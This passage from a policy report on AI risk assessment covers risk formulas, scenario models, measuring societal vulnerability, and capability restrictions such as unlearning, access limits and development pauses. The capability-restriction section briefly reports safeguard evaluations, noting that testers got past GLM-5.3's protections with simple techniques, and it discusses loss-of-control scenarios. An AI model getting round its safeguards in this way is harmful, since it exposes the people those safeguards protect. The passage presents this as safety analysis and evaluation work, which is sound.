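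Cox proposes predicting the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then choosing the defence that leaves the defender best off after that response. Where the defender can't tell what the attacker knows, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence whose worst plausible result is least bad. In the invented example, both approaches would favour repairing a flaw in software that all 1,000 sites use over protecting half of them, because the repair leaves no weaker half to attack.

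Defences can also discourage attacks altogether. In Brown and Cox's example, the defender is safest when the attacker can investigate both plans, because there is then a 28% chance that the attacker will find that neither works and give up. Switching can weaken restrictions too, because criminals refused help by one AI model may find another that will provide it. The objection therefore applies to both kinds of measure, and how much it matters in practice depends on how easily the attacker can find an alternative.

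### Probabilities that nobody knows

Zanotti and colleagues favour the three-part division but question whether officials could assign numbers to its parts for general-purpose models. Their companion chapter, *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, describes *severe uncertainty*, in which people may foresee an outcome but can't attach a meaningful probability to it. Before a company releases a model that writes software, anyone can predict that somebody will trick it into writing malicious code, but it is much less clear how to estimate the probability. Exposure is also uncertain, because people keep finding new uses for the model. Without knowing the harmful uses or the people they would affect, an assessor can't estimate vulnerability either.

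One study suggests that estimates of AI risk can depend heavily on who makes them. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity specialists how much AI would increase the risk of one kind of ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a small company's files and demand payment. They put the same questions to a language model playing the parts of five specialists. The human specialists estimated much larger increases in risk than the model did, in some cases more than ten times as large. They also disagreed with one another, especially about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers.

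Disagreement about existential risk is even wider. According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the middle 90% of answers from 1,321 AI researchers ranged from 0% to 70%. Language models' answers varied much less, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. But these models learn from much of the same text, so the similarity of their answers is weak evidence that they are right.

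Officials can sometimes choose well between measures even when the size of a risk is uncertain. If the annual loss in the invented example were really $100 million, or $10,000 million, patching would still save two and a half times as much as the restriction over three years, because the total multiplies both savings. The government also needs to judge only whether the restriction will last longer than 15 months, not exactly how long it will last. More generally, Brown and Cox point out that information has no value to a decision-maker if it couldn't change the decision. The total does matter when officials compare the saving with its cost, or one risk with another, and they need these comparisons to set priorities across a whole government.

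It may be more honest to make such comparisons with rough ranges than with single figures. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) has assessors choose broad bands for likelihood and severity, each of which can cover a factor of ten, and record the assumptions behind each choice. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey of 272 experts, similarly asked them to spread probability across different levels of harm within five years instead of giving one expected figure. However, if an assessor multiplies three quantities, each known only to within a factor of ten, the product could be uncertain by a factor of 1,000.

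Touzet and colleagues still defend using numbers, because an expert who gives a number with a range shows how unsure they are and lets others check the estimate against later events. They also warn that people give too much weight to figures that look precise. Both points seem right, but ranges help only with harms that somebody has thought of. A use of a general-purpose model that nobody has foreseen won't appear in the calculation, and the objection by Zanotti and colleagues remains strongest for such uses.

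### Harm that is permanent

The formula also assumes that losses are things people can count and compare. Hendrycks and Mazeika's longer version, which takes account of recovery, shows where that assumption fails:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to Cope

A hospital that can restore its records from backups has a high ability to cope, so its risk is lower. But Hendrycks and Mazeika write that if people lose control of a powerful AI system, their ability to cope may be zero. Because the formula divides by the ability to cope, the risk is undefined at zero and grows without limit as that ability shrinks towards zero. Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that existential risks are limitlessly great.

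Taken literally, this infinite score makes ranking impossible. A measure that removed 99% of the hazard would leave an infinite risk infinite. A one-in-a-million chance of permanent catastrophe would count the same as a one-in-ten chance, and either would outweigh every finite risk. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Scoring the ability to cope from 1 to 11 instead of from 0 to 10 would remove the infinity without changing anything in the world.

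The best reply is to read the equation less literally. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the shorter formula "notional", and the division sign in the longer one can likewise be read to mean only that risk grows as the ability to recover shrinks. Officials can then set aside the infinite loss and compare measures by how much they reduce the probability of a permanent catastrophe.

Hendrycks and Mazeika offer a scale for this, called *nines of reliability*. If p is the probability that nothing goes wrong, the number of nines is:

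k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, and one that works 99.99% of the time has four. Each extra nine makes failure ten times less likely. If the annual chance of catastrophe is constant, each extra nine also makes the expected time until catastrophe ten times longer, so reducing the chance from 1% to 0.1% a year extends that time from about 100 years to about 1,000. For this reason, Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that more reliability remains highly valuable even when a system is very reliable.

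That argument holds only if no other danger is comparable to AI. Suppose AI has a 1% chance a year of ending civilisation, and all other causes combined have another 1%, so the expected time is about 50 years. Making AI ten times safer extends it to about 91 years. Making AI ten times safer again extends it only to about 99, because most of the remaining risk comes from other causes. Counting nines makes it possible again to compare measures against permanent harm, but the value of each extra nine depends on the size of the other risks.

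Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks. A government could do the same for AI by first rejecting any option that leaves too great a chance of permanent catastrophe, and then using costs and savings to choose among the rest. However, guarantees are harder to give for AI. Engineers can often derive them from a machine's design, but developers train AI models instead of designing each part, and nobody yet understands the models' inner workings well enough to give similar assurances. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety developers can prove.

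### Following the steps from hazard to harm

*Scenario-based risk modelling* starts from a particular way harm could occur. Touzet and colleagues define it as combining two tasks, first setting out the causal steps from hazard to harm, then estimating how likely the steps are and how much harm would result.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a detailed version in six stages:

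1. Choose scenarios that combine a type of attacker, a target and a method.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success at each step, and the damage.
3. Estimate these figures for attackers who get no useful help from AI.
4. Choose tests of AI ability that are relevant to the steps.
5. Ask experts how each figure would change if attackers had an AI model that could pass tests of a given difficulty.
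6. Combine the estimates by computer, drawing thousands of possible values from the experts' ranges to produce a range of possible losses.

This method also multiplies. The main difference is that it divides success into steps, and experts estimate the chance of each step assuming the attacker has completed the one before. In the invented example, the 2% failure rate might be the product of a 40% chance that criminals get into a site's network, a 50% chance that, once inside, they reach its important systems, and a 10% chance that they then lock the records beyond quick recovery.

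The breakdown shows where better AI would be most dangerous. Criminals already get into the network 40% of the time, so an AI model that always got them in would multiply the loss by only 2.5. One that raised the success rate of the last step from 10% to 40% would quadruple the loss to $4,000 million. Murray and colleagues use the same logic to decide what to ask experts, skipping any step that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time.

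A defence may achieve less than an official expects if attackers have another way in, which a single figure for vulnerability would not show. Suppose criminals can enter through a software flaw, which works 20% of the time, or by tricking an employee, which works 25% of the time. If the two are independent, at least one works 40% of the time (0.20 + 0.25 − 0.05). Removing the flaw still leaves the 25% chance of tricking an employee. If nothing else changes, the failure rate falls from 2% to 1.25%, and the annual loss from $1,000 million to $625 million.

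Murray, Quarks and colleagues used the method on nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur email fraud to espionage by governments. They considered the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. None of these four factors accounted for most of AI's effect in every scenario. A measure that works well against one kind of attack may therefore do little against another, which is a reason not to prioritise one factor across all of cybersecurity.

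Their estimates call for caution. They rest on AI models available in October 2025, and simulated experts supplied the figures for AI's effect in eight of the nine scenarios. In two scenarios, the estimated risk fell when attackers used AI. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts, whose estimates allowed for AI tools misleading skilled attackers and had narrower ranges than the original data justified. The risk models also leave out how defenders would react. Murray and colleagues recommend using the numbers to compare risks, not to forecast actual losses.

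A more detailed model also takes more work from experts. For the ransomware scenario alone, each human expert had to make about 50 sets of estimates, and only nine of the 43 experts approached took part. Adding steps makes each estimate easier, but it increases the chance that the model will leave out another route to the same harm. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as labour market disruption.

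Some of the benefit doesn't require numbers. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps the steps for six dangers, including biological weapons and both sudden and gradual loss of control, without estimating their probabilities. Officials can use such a map to look for a measure that would interrupt each step, even when the risk is too uncertain to calculate.

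Another approach uses a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of how the probability of each event depends on others. Jackson and colleagues explain that such a network can include defences and help officials judge whether a risk has crossed a limit. But a standard network can't represent a loop in which attackers and defenders keep reacting to each other. Jackson and colleagues found no agreement on which method suits which AI risk, although the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to use "state of the art" methods.

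The three-factor formula is more useful than scenario models at the start, when officials need a quick list of options and want to avoid considering only the AI model or only its victims. It can also compare two measures against the same danger if the factors are reasonably stable, as with a common dosing error. Scenario models are better for deliberate attacks, dangers with several routes to harm, and expensive decisions that depend on one uncertain step. In the invented example, the formula is enough to show that a longer-lasting measure can beat a stronger one, but deciding whether to spend the $600 million on patching or on training employees to recognise fraudulent emails would require a model of how the criminals get in.

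## Can exposure and vulnerability to AI be measured?

Researchers can measure parts of a society's exposure and vulnerability to AI risks, but they can't yet show that these measurements predict how much harm AI will do. The formula and the scenario models both need these measurements. Most testing so far has covered the hazard, because developers test what their models can do and few people study the society the models are released into. Since 2025, researchers have tried to measure exposure and vulnerability using national statistics, companies' public documents and expert ratings. Disaster agencies have worked on a similar problem for more than a decade, but their main index relies on data that AI researchers don't have.

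### Why most tests concern the hazard

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides safety tests into three layers. For a chatbot that makes false statements, a *capability* test counts how often it makes them. A *human interaction* test examines whether people believe them. A *systemic impact* test looks for wider effects, such as a loss of trust in the news, which depend partly on whether a society has fact-checkers and other reliable sources of information. Capability tests measure the hazard, but they can't measure how many people would rely on the chatbot or how badly its errors would hurt them.

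Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected all the tests they knew of up to October 2023. Most of these tests measured capabilities, and few measured the other two layers. The researchers called this the *context gap*, and thought it partly reflected which results companies publish when they launch a model.

A newer survey, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), suggests that developers still have little incentive to evaluate these impacts. It covered 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, on topics such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial. In interviews, developers said they gave such disclosures low priority unless they helped sell the product or comply with a rule. Even this survey left out effects on society as a whole, because they depend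 on where and how people use a model.

The gap also has practical causes. A developer has the model before anyone else and can run the same test on every version. Many developers have also set capability thresholds, which are test results that trigger extra safeguards, so they need capability tests to apply their own policies. Testing whether hospitals could survive a cyberattack requires access to the hospitals, and the answer differs from country to country. Assessing the whole risk therefore takes both governments and developers. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* by Gandhi and colleagues notes that governments are better placed to collect data on preparedness, while developers know more about what their models can do and how people use them.

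### A framework for countries

Gandhi and colleagues designed their framework to narrow the context gap. They sort indicators into vulnerability (background conditions that make harm worse), coping capacity and adaptive capacity. They worked out examples for two kinds of attack:

| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Vulnerability** | Use of the internet and online banking; number and severity of past attacks | Hospital beds per person; population density; presence of terrorist groups; availability of weapons materials |
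| **Coping capacity** | Incident response teams; number of security professionals; how widely organisations install software repairs | Stockpiles of medicines; trained emergency workers; systems for detecting outbreaks |
| **Adaptive capacity** | Training of future specialists; security standards for infrastructure; AI tools for defence | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA; long-term emergency planning; AI tools for detecting outbreaks |

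Other indicators, such as national income, tax revenue and the state of democracy, apply to both kinds of attack.

Some of these entries would change category under the rule of classifying each fact by its role in a scenario. Terrorist groups and weapons materials affect who could carry out an attack, so they belong with the hazard. The number of past cyberattacks reflects the attackers' efforts as well as the victims' weaknesses, and a country that detects attacks well will record more of them.

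Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, using public data. The results depend heavily on the choice of indicator. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, puts Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, but only 15% of Australian government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. Australia's healthcare system has the fifth-highest score in the world on one international index, but the country has 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. An official could use either pair of figures to argue that Australia is well or badly prepared.

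The trial was more useful for finding specific gaps. Australia didn't require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Only two of six Queensland hospitals surveyed had held training for chemical and biological incidents in the previous year. Gandhi and colleagues concluded that Australia could improve its emergency medical supplies, screening, training, government cybersecurity and cybersecurity workforce. Very little of this is specific to AI, so officials can act on it without forecasting what AI will do. But the trial doesn't show which gaps AI has made more urgent.

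Gandhi and colleagues didn't try to give Australia an overall score, because the trial was meant to explore the practical difficulties an assessor would face. The main difficulty was the lack of a baseline. They had not defined an adequate level of resilience or collected the same data for other countries, so they couldn't tell whether Australia's results were good enough. Many of their sources were rankings, which don't solve the problem because the top-ranked country could still be badly prepared for an engineered pandemic if every other country is too. Recent data were also hard to find, and no cybersecurity index offered usable figures for its separate parts. For one entry, the national plan for chemical and biological incidents, the assessment includes a grade of B-minus from Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

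An overall score would also have been a problem because the categories can overlap. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that vulnerability may overlap with coping capacity. For example, the framework counts a shortage of hospital beds as a vulnerability, but a health service also uses beds to cope with an outbreak. The Australian assessment lists the same perfect score for public risk communication under both coping and adaptive capacity, so adding up the categories would count it twice.

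Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would occur if society made no meaningful response. This would cleanly separate vulnerability from society's response, but they decided it would be too difficult to measure. People almost always respond to real disasters in some way, so an assessor would have to estimate what would have happened if they hadn't.

They also considered including loss of control over AI, but found the available definitions too undeveloped to assess a whole society. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) has since proposed one, a "state of vulnerability" in which an advanced AI system has, or could get, enough capabilities, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. A government could start measuring this by counting the critical services in which AI systems can act without approval. But the definition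 includes the system's capabilities, so a measure based on it would combine the hazard with society's vulnerability.

### A version for companies

A national assessment takes the spread of AI as given, although companies decide much of it when they choose which products to sell and how much freedom to give them. Simons and colleagues therefore adapted the framework to assess how a company that supplies AI agents affects the resilience of others, using 16 indicators. The vulnerability indicators include how widely customers use the agents and how much the agents may do without approval. Those for coping capacity include ways to stop an agent and repair the damage, and those for adaptive capacity include outside testing and public incident reports.

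Simons and colleagues tested the indicators on 21 public documents from Microsoft, a company they chose partly because it publishes an unusual amount about AI governance. They searched for 306 keywords and kept 142 relevant excerpts. Coverage was strongest for activities that support both resilience and sales, such as verifying the identity of agents, testing their capabilities and selling security products. It was weakest where a firm promise might cost the company money. The documents contained no commitment to an emergency shutdown and little about incidents. They also described a move from AI assistants towards largely autonomous "digital workers", which Simons and colleagues saw as increasing society's vulnerability.

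The trial also shows why counting mentions can mislead. Risk thresholds had the most excerpts of any indicator (25), but the policy behind them required further review and safeguards for models in the highest risk tier rather than prohibiting their release. Repairing errors had 15 excerpts, also among the most. Simons and colleagues read them and found that "remediation" usually meant fixing a security problem, and that Microsoft had made no commitment to compensate people harmed by its agents.

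The results describe what Microsoft discloses, and the company may do more or less in practice. Simons and colleagues also do not know whether companies with better coverage have fewer or less serious incidents, and they propose testing this against incident databases. Without such a test, a regulator who rewarded high scores might improve companies' documents without making their products safer.

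### What experts think

Where data are missing, researchers can ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts in three rounds from September to November 2025. It used the *Delphi method*, in which people answer the same questions several times and see the group's answers in between. Between rounds, the experts also read each other's anonymous reasons and could then change their own ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

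The experts rated vulnerability from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely) for seven kinds of actor and 14 sectors of the economy. They rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts assessed each one. For nearly every risk, the median rating was 4 or 5 for people who use AI and for members of the public affected by it. Companies that provide computing power and data mostly received a 2. The experts rated information, national security and finance as the most vulnerable sectors.

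When rating responsibility, the experts gave developers of general-purpose AI, as well as governments, regulators and standards bodies, a median of 4 or 5 for most risks, but the affected public only a 2 or 3. They saw vulnerability as spread widely across society, but placed the main responsibility for reducing the risks on a few kinds of organisation. The survey paper compares this to aviation, where passengers suffer most from a crash but manufacturers and regulators have to prevent it. It argues that AI still lacks most of the liability rules and enforcement that make this arrangement work in aviation. The same split may help explain the context gap, since a developer gains little from paying to measure how badly its product could hurt other people.

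The responsibility ratings combine who should act, who is able to and who causes the harm. A government could receive a 5 for its power to regulate even if an expert thought it had done nothing to cause the problem. The vulnerability ratings are of limited use for national planning because each sector received one rating for the whole world. The same rating covers a hospital that keeps paper records and offline backups and one that keeps neither.

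The experts may also worry more about AI than most people, since all of them specialise in AI risk and some put themselves forward for the survey. Most (79%) came from Europe or North America. They reached consensus on 81% of the ratings of extreme vulnerability but only 14% of the ratings of moderate vulnerability. According to the survey, better evidence could settle many disagreements about vulnerability, but disagreements about responsibility are mostly about values. The ratings are therefore a reasonable guide to which sectors to measure first, but they are not a good substitute for those measurements.

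### What companies report

Annual reports are a cheaper way to follow a whole economy. British companies have to describe their main risks in them every year, and their boards are accountable for the content. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a language model to classify mentions of AI in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 listed British companies. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025.

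Jaworski and Sutton called a disclosure substantive if it described how the risk could arise and what the company was doing about it, with specific controls, systems or targets. By that standard, only 4.3% of the 2025 reports had substantive disclosures of AI risk. Most of the others named a problem, such as new regulation, without explaining how it could arise or how the company was responding.

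The differences between companies suggest where a government might look more closely. In data infrastructure, 55% of the 2025 reports described using AI, but only 2 of 20 mentioned it as a risk. Energy companies rarely mentioned AI use or risk, so they may use less AI. On AIM, the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies, 6.4% of reports mentioned AI risk, compared with 57.8% on the main market. Smaller companies may have overlooked the risk, but AIM also has lighter reporting rules. The reports also give a first indication of how far companies depend on the same AI suppliers. Microsoft was named most often, though fewer than a fifth of reports named any supplier.

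Jaworski and Sutton warn that "disclosure is not exposure". A company may say nothing about AI because AI hardly affects it, because it hasn't noticed the risk, or because its lawyers advised silence. The model that classified the passages also makes errors. In a check against 474 passages labelled by a person, it found 97% of the mentions of AI risk. Of the passages it flagged as mentioning AI risk, 82% were correct, but only 57% of those it flagged for AI use were. The check covered only large companies' reports from 2023 and 2024, so the figures for small companies are less certain.

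The annual reports are least informative about harm. Across all the years, Jaworski and Sutton found only four reports in which they could confirm that AI had caused an incident. They think this is almost certainly because companies report incidents elsewhere, not because incidents are rare. Annual reports can show what companies are starting to worry about, but not whether the worried companies are the ones that suffer harm.

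### How disaster agencies do it

The *INFORM Risk Index* estimates the risk of humanitarian crises in 191 countries. The European Commission runs it with UN agencies and aid organisations, and first published it in 2014. The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, explains in *INFORM Risk Methodology* that the index combines three scores, each from 0 to 10:

Risk = (hazard and exposure × vulnerability × lack of coping capacity)^(1/3)

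The cube root keeps the result on the same scale. Hazard and exposure share one score because even a severe hazard creates no risk where nobody is exposed to it. That score also covers weaknesses that matter only for a particular hazard, such as houses that can't withstand strong winds. The other two scores cover conditions that matter in almost any crisis, such as poverty and weak government institutions.

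The formula produces a score for comparing countries, not an estimate of expected loss. Halving one of the three scores lowers the result by only about 21%. Countries with different problems can also get the same result. For example, a country with scores of 8, 2 and 4 has a risk of 4, as does a country with three scores of 4. The first may need to move people away from danger, while the second may need some work in all three areas. Officials setting priorities therefore need the separate scores more than the combined one.

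INFORM has far more data than any measure of AI risk. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek (2024), in *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index*, found that it used 74 indicators, that about 90% of the data points were available, and that 83% of the data were no more than four years old. Each country also has a reliability rating that reflects whether its data are old or incomplete and whether it is at war. The auditors found that the rankings changed little when they tried other weights and formulas, but they caution that a statistically sound index may still measure the wrong thing. Even with so much data, the leading indices of disaster and climate risk agree surprisingly little about which countries are most exposed.

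The most important difference is the record of past events. People have recorded earthquakes, floods and epidemics for generations, along with the deaths and damage they caused. Researchers can use these records to estimate how often a hazard will strike a place and which communities will suffer most. The Joint Research Centre can state, for example, that disasters kill, injure and displace people mainly in developing countries, while the economic costs fall mainly on industrialised ones. Nobody has a comparable record for AI, so Gandhi and colleagues had to borrow methods designed for shocks with little or no history.

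The lack of records also makes missing data harder to interpret. INFORM can usually enter a zero when a country has no figures for people exposed to Ebola, because the disease doesn't occur there. But a company may use AI without mentioning it in its annual report, so recording its exposure as zero would be a guess.

INFORM also accounts only partly for change over time. Its climate version uses projections to adjust hazard and exposure, but the Joint Research Centre has not yet adjusted vulnerability or coping capacity. Leaving those two fixed would be riskier for AI, because a hospital can come to depend on a new AI system within a year.

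### What a national measure would need

A usable measure would start with one kind of harm, because a country can be ready for a cyberattack and unprepared for an epidemic. If the harm is criminals using AI to attack hospitals, exposure could be measured by the number of hospitals whose systems can be reached from the internet. Vulnerability could be measured by the share of those hospitals that leave known software flaws unrepaired for more than a month, and coping capacity by how long a hospital takes to restore its records in an unannounced drill. These measures overlap little, and a poor result on each would need a different remedy.

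Measures like these would also ease the baseline problem. A government can decide that hospitals must restore their records within two days, for example, and then count how many do, without knowing how other countries perform. A drill also gives stronger evidence than a written plan, which matters because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to build resilience as "uneven and largely untested". If an index gives points for adopting a measure that doesn't work, a country's score could rise while its people remain just as vulnerable.

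The government would need data from hospitals, which know how they use AI, from developers, who can see some of what their customers do with it, and from security agencies, which know what attacks are succeeding. The figures would need frequent updates and a reliability rating like INFORM's. People who might be harmed should also have a say in which risks to include, as Gandhi and colleagues recommend, because comparing a disrupted hospital with a breach of privacy requires a value judgement.

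A national measure would most need records of what goes wrong. If hospitals had to report serious AI-related incidents, including near misses, researchers could check whether hospitals with better scores suffered less harm, and drop indicators that were unrelated to harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists institutions' ability to recover from disruption among its research goals, but also reports gaps in how incident response works in practice. Until such records exist, a government can use indicators to find obvious weaknesses, such as the missing DNA screening in Australia. Estimating how much harm fixing them would prevent will be much harder, and a government would need that estimate to compare fixing them with restricting AI.

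## What does restricting dangerous capabilities achieve, and how long does it last?

Restricting capabilities lowers the hazard by limiting what AI models can do or who can use them. It mostly delays misuse, because other developers usually reproduce a new capability within months, and some of them publish the weights. The value of a restriction therefore depends on how long the delay lasts and whether anyone uses that time to prepare.

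### Six kinds of restriction

A developer can choose not to train a dangerous capability, for example by leaving papers on dangerous viruses out of the training data or giving the model no practice at breaking into computers. The Chinese company Z.ai instead trained its model GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Leaving out that practice might not have been enough, because skill at ordinary programming carries over to hacking. Z.ai wrote that the model's cyber capabilities had developed faster than expected, according to KIberblick's German news article *GLM-5.3* (2026).

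A developer can also try to remove a capability afterwards, by training the model further until it performs badly on the subject. Researchers call this *unlearning*. It often hides knowledge instead of erasing it, and more training can bring the knowledge back. Neither method stops a user from giving the model the missing material to read.

Refusals and filters leave the capability in place. Limits on access go further because they let the developer decide who may use the model at all. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find a way into a computer system and build the whole attack unaided. The company gave the model only to trusted defenders, as Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) of Anthropic recount in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*.

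Refusals and access limits work only while the developer keeps the model's weights private. Publishing the weights also permanently ends the developer's ability to monitor for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

Finally, developers or governments can pause development, so that nobody trains a more capable model for a time. Unlike the other five restrictions, which require somebody to recognise a dangerous capability first, a pause can also hold back capabilities that nobody has foreseen.

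### What triggers a restriction

Many leading developers have written safety frameworks that set capability thresholds for adding safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to give a novice real help with a known biological weapon. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. OpenAI also said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. One company's restrictions may therefore depend partly on what its least cautious competitor does.

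Thresholds leave much to the developer's judgement. When Z.ai found that GLM-5.3 was unexpectedly good at hacking, it held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. Simons and colleagues found that Microsoft's policy does not rule out release even in its highest risk tier.

Few laws require a particular restriction. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to test them, reduce the risks, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such a risk. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt a developer from these duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and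 follow it, but lets them choose their own thresholds. Neither law bans open-weight models. Mozilla's technology chief writes in the company's *The state of open source AI* (2026) that Washington debated a ban over the summer and decided against it.

### The case for acting on the hazard

A restriction takes effect before anyone is harmed, and it requires few people to cooperate. In the invented example of attacks on hospitals and other sites, patching depended on 1,000 organisations. By contrast, only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, and they all need large numbers of advanced chips from a narrow supply chain.

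Restriction also lets a developer publish a model's weights later, whereas publishing them can't be undone. And some dangers may have no other defence. If a model could help someone design a virus for which no vaccine or treatment exists, limiting access to the model might be the main protection until researchers developed one.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI systems that might themselves destroy or disempower humanity. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. According to the essay, safe development needs progress in making AI systems safe, the ability to judge how risky the next step is, and *capability restraint*, the ability to steer or stop development when safety requires it. Making each generation of AI safe takes time, even if AI systems do most of the research. If there is too little time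 before the next generation, somebody has to delay it. Opponents of restraint can deny that this situation is realistic, but Carlsmith thinks their position amounts to "our plan is to die" if they accept that it is.

This is a strong argument for being able to stop, but it doesn't establish that anyone should stop now. Carlsmith puts particular weight on developing the ability to stop, which he calls "building the brakes", but also says that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably already be using a lot of restraint.

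The main difficulties are practical, especially between countries that don't trust each other. Inspectors can monitor large collections of chips much more easily than research on better training methods. As those methods improve, any computing power outside the agreement's control can train a more capable model, so the agreement weakens over time. A simple halt, which Carlsmith calls "red-lighting", is easier to design than a system that lets safety research continue and approves new models once they are safe enough. An international body that approved models might need to see developers' secrets, which governments may refuse to share.

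Carlsmith also warns that restraint could concentrate power in the hands of whoever controls the approved projects, or give authoritarian governments an advantage. It could also create an "overhang", in which progress builds up during the halt and then reaches a society that has had no chance to adapt. In that case, a measure that lowered the hazard for a few years would leave people more vulnerable when it ended.

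### Why restrictions wear off

*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025) explains why misuse is especially hard to restrict for long. Some policies have a *frontier target*, meaning they apply to whichever models are currently most capable. Training those models keeps getting more expensive, so few organisations can do it. Other policies have a *fixed-capability target*, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Once one developer has reached that level, reaching it again quickly becomes cheaper.

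If the first model with a dangerous capability costs $100 million to train, and the cost falls by two-thirds every year, matching it would cost about $1.2 million four years later. A regulator who began by watching a few companies would then have to watch thousands of organisations. Toner compares this with a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion. Running a model gets cheaper too. A 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the best models by a year or less.

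Safeguards also vary between models, and weak safeguards on one model undercut strong ones on another. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive hacking and potentially harmful biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.3 came with more protection, but Fasano and colleagues got past it in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this comparison. However, AISI also reports that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of recent open-weight models, including GLM-5.2.

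Stealing a model's weights can end a restriction as suddenly as publishing them. Defenders may be worse off after a theft, because they might not know it happened. Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights, by training their own model on its answers.

### Lost uses

A restriction usually stops some good uses along with the bad, because the skill that helps a criminal find a security flaw also helps a hospital's security team find it first. How many good uses it stops for each bad one depends heavily on how rare misuse is. Suppose a developer receives a million questions about computer security in a week, and 1,000 of them come from criminals. A filter that blocks 95% of the criminals' questions and 2% of the others stops 950 harmful questions and 19,980 legitimate ones, or about 21 legitimate questions for each harmful one. The filter does more good than harm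 only if answering a criminal's question does more than 21 times as much harm as blocking a legitimate one. That is easily true of help with a virus that could start a pandemic, but it may not be true of help with flaws in a small shop's website.

Checking users' identities can improve the balance, since known security teams can then skip the filter. But it favours organisations large enough for an AI developer to know and trust. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai raised this objection when it launched GLM-5.3, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools and that a few companies shouldn't control them. The argument has some force because small teams maintain software that many others rely on. It doesn't answer the critics in the same report, who say that safeguards become harder to enforce after people have downloaded a model.

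Withholding weights also means losing the benefits of open-weight models. A hospital can run such a model on its own computers without sending patients' data to anyone, and no supplier can change or withdraw it. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, describes farmers in East Africa who use a small model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava plants without a signal. Mozilla's technology chief says in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Because few of these uses need a model that can build a cyberattack, they are a good reason not to restrict open-weight models in general but a weaker reason to publish the few that are dangerous.

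### How far behind are open-weight models?

The time it takes open-weight models to catch up gives a rough measure of how long a restriction on closed models lasts. Estimates range from about two to ten months, partly because researchers measure different things.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compares models on a general index of ability. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high and counts the days between them. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. But Kimi's weights had come out on 4 November, only 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level. The 93 days measure how far behind open-weight models were in December, but the 64 days matter for judging a restriction because they measure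 how long that level of ability could not be downloaded.

For the same reason, an open-weight model that arrives late doesn't extend the delay when a more capable one is already available. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when its weights were released on 1 December, but the more capable Kimi had already been available for almost a month.

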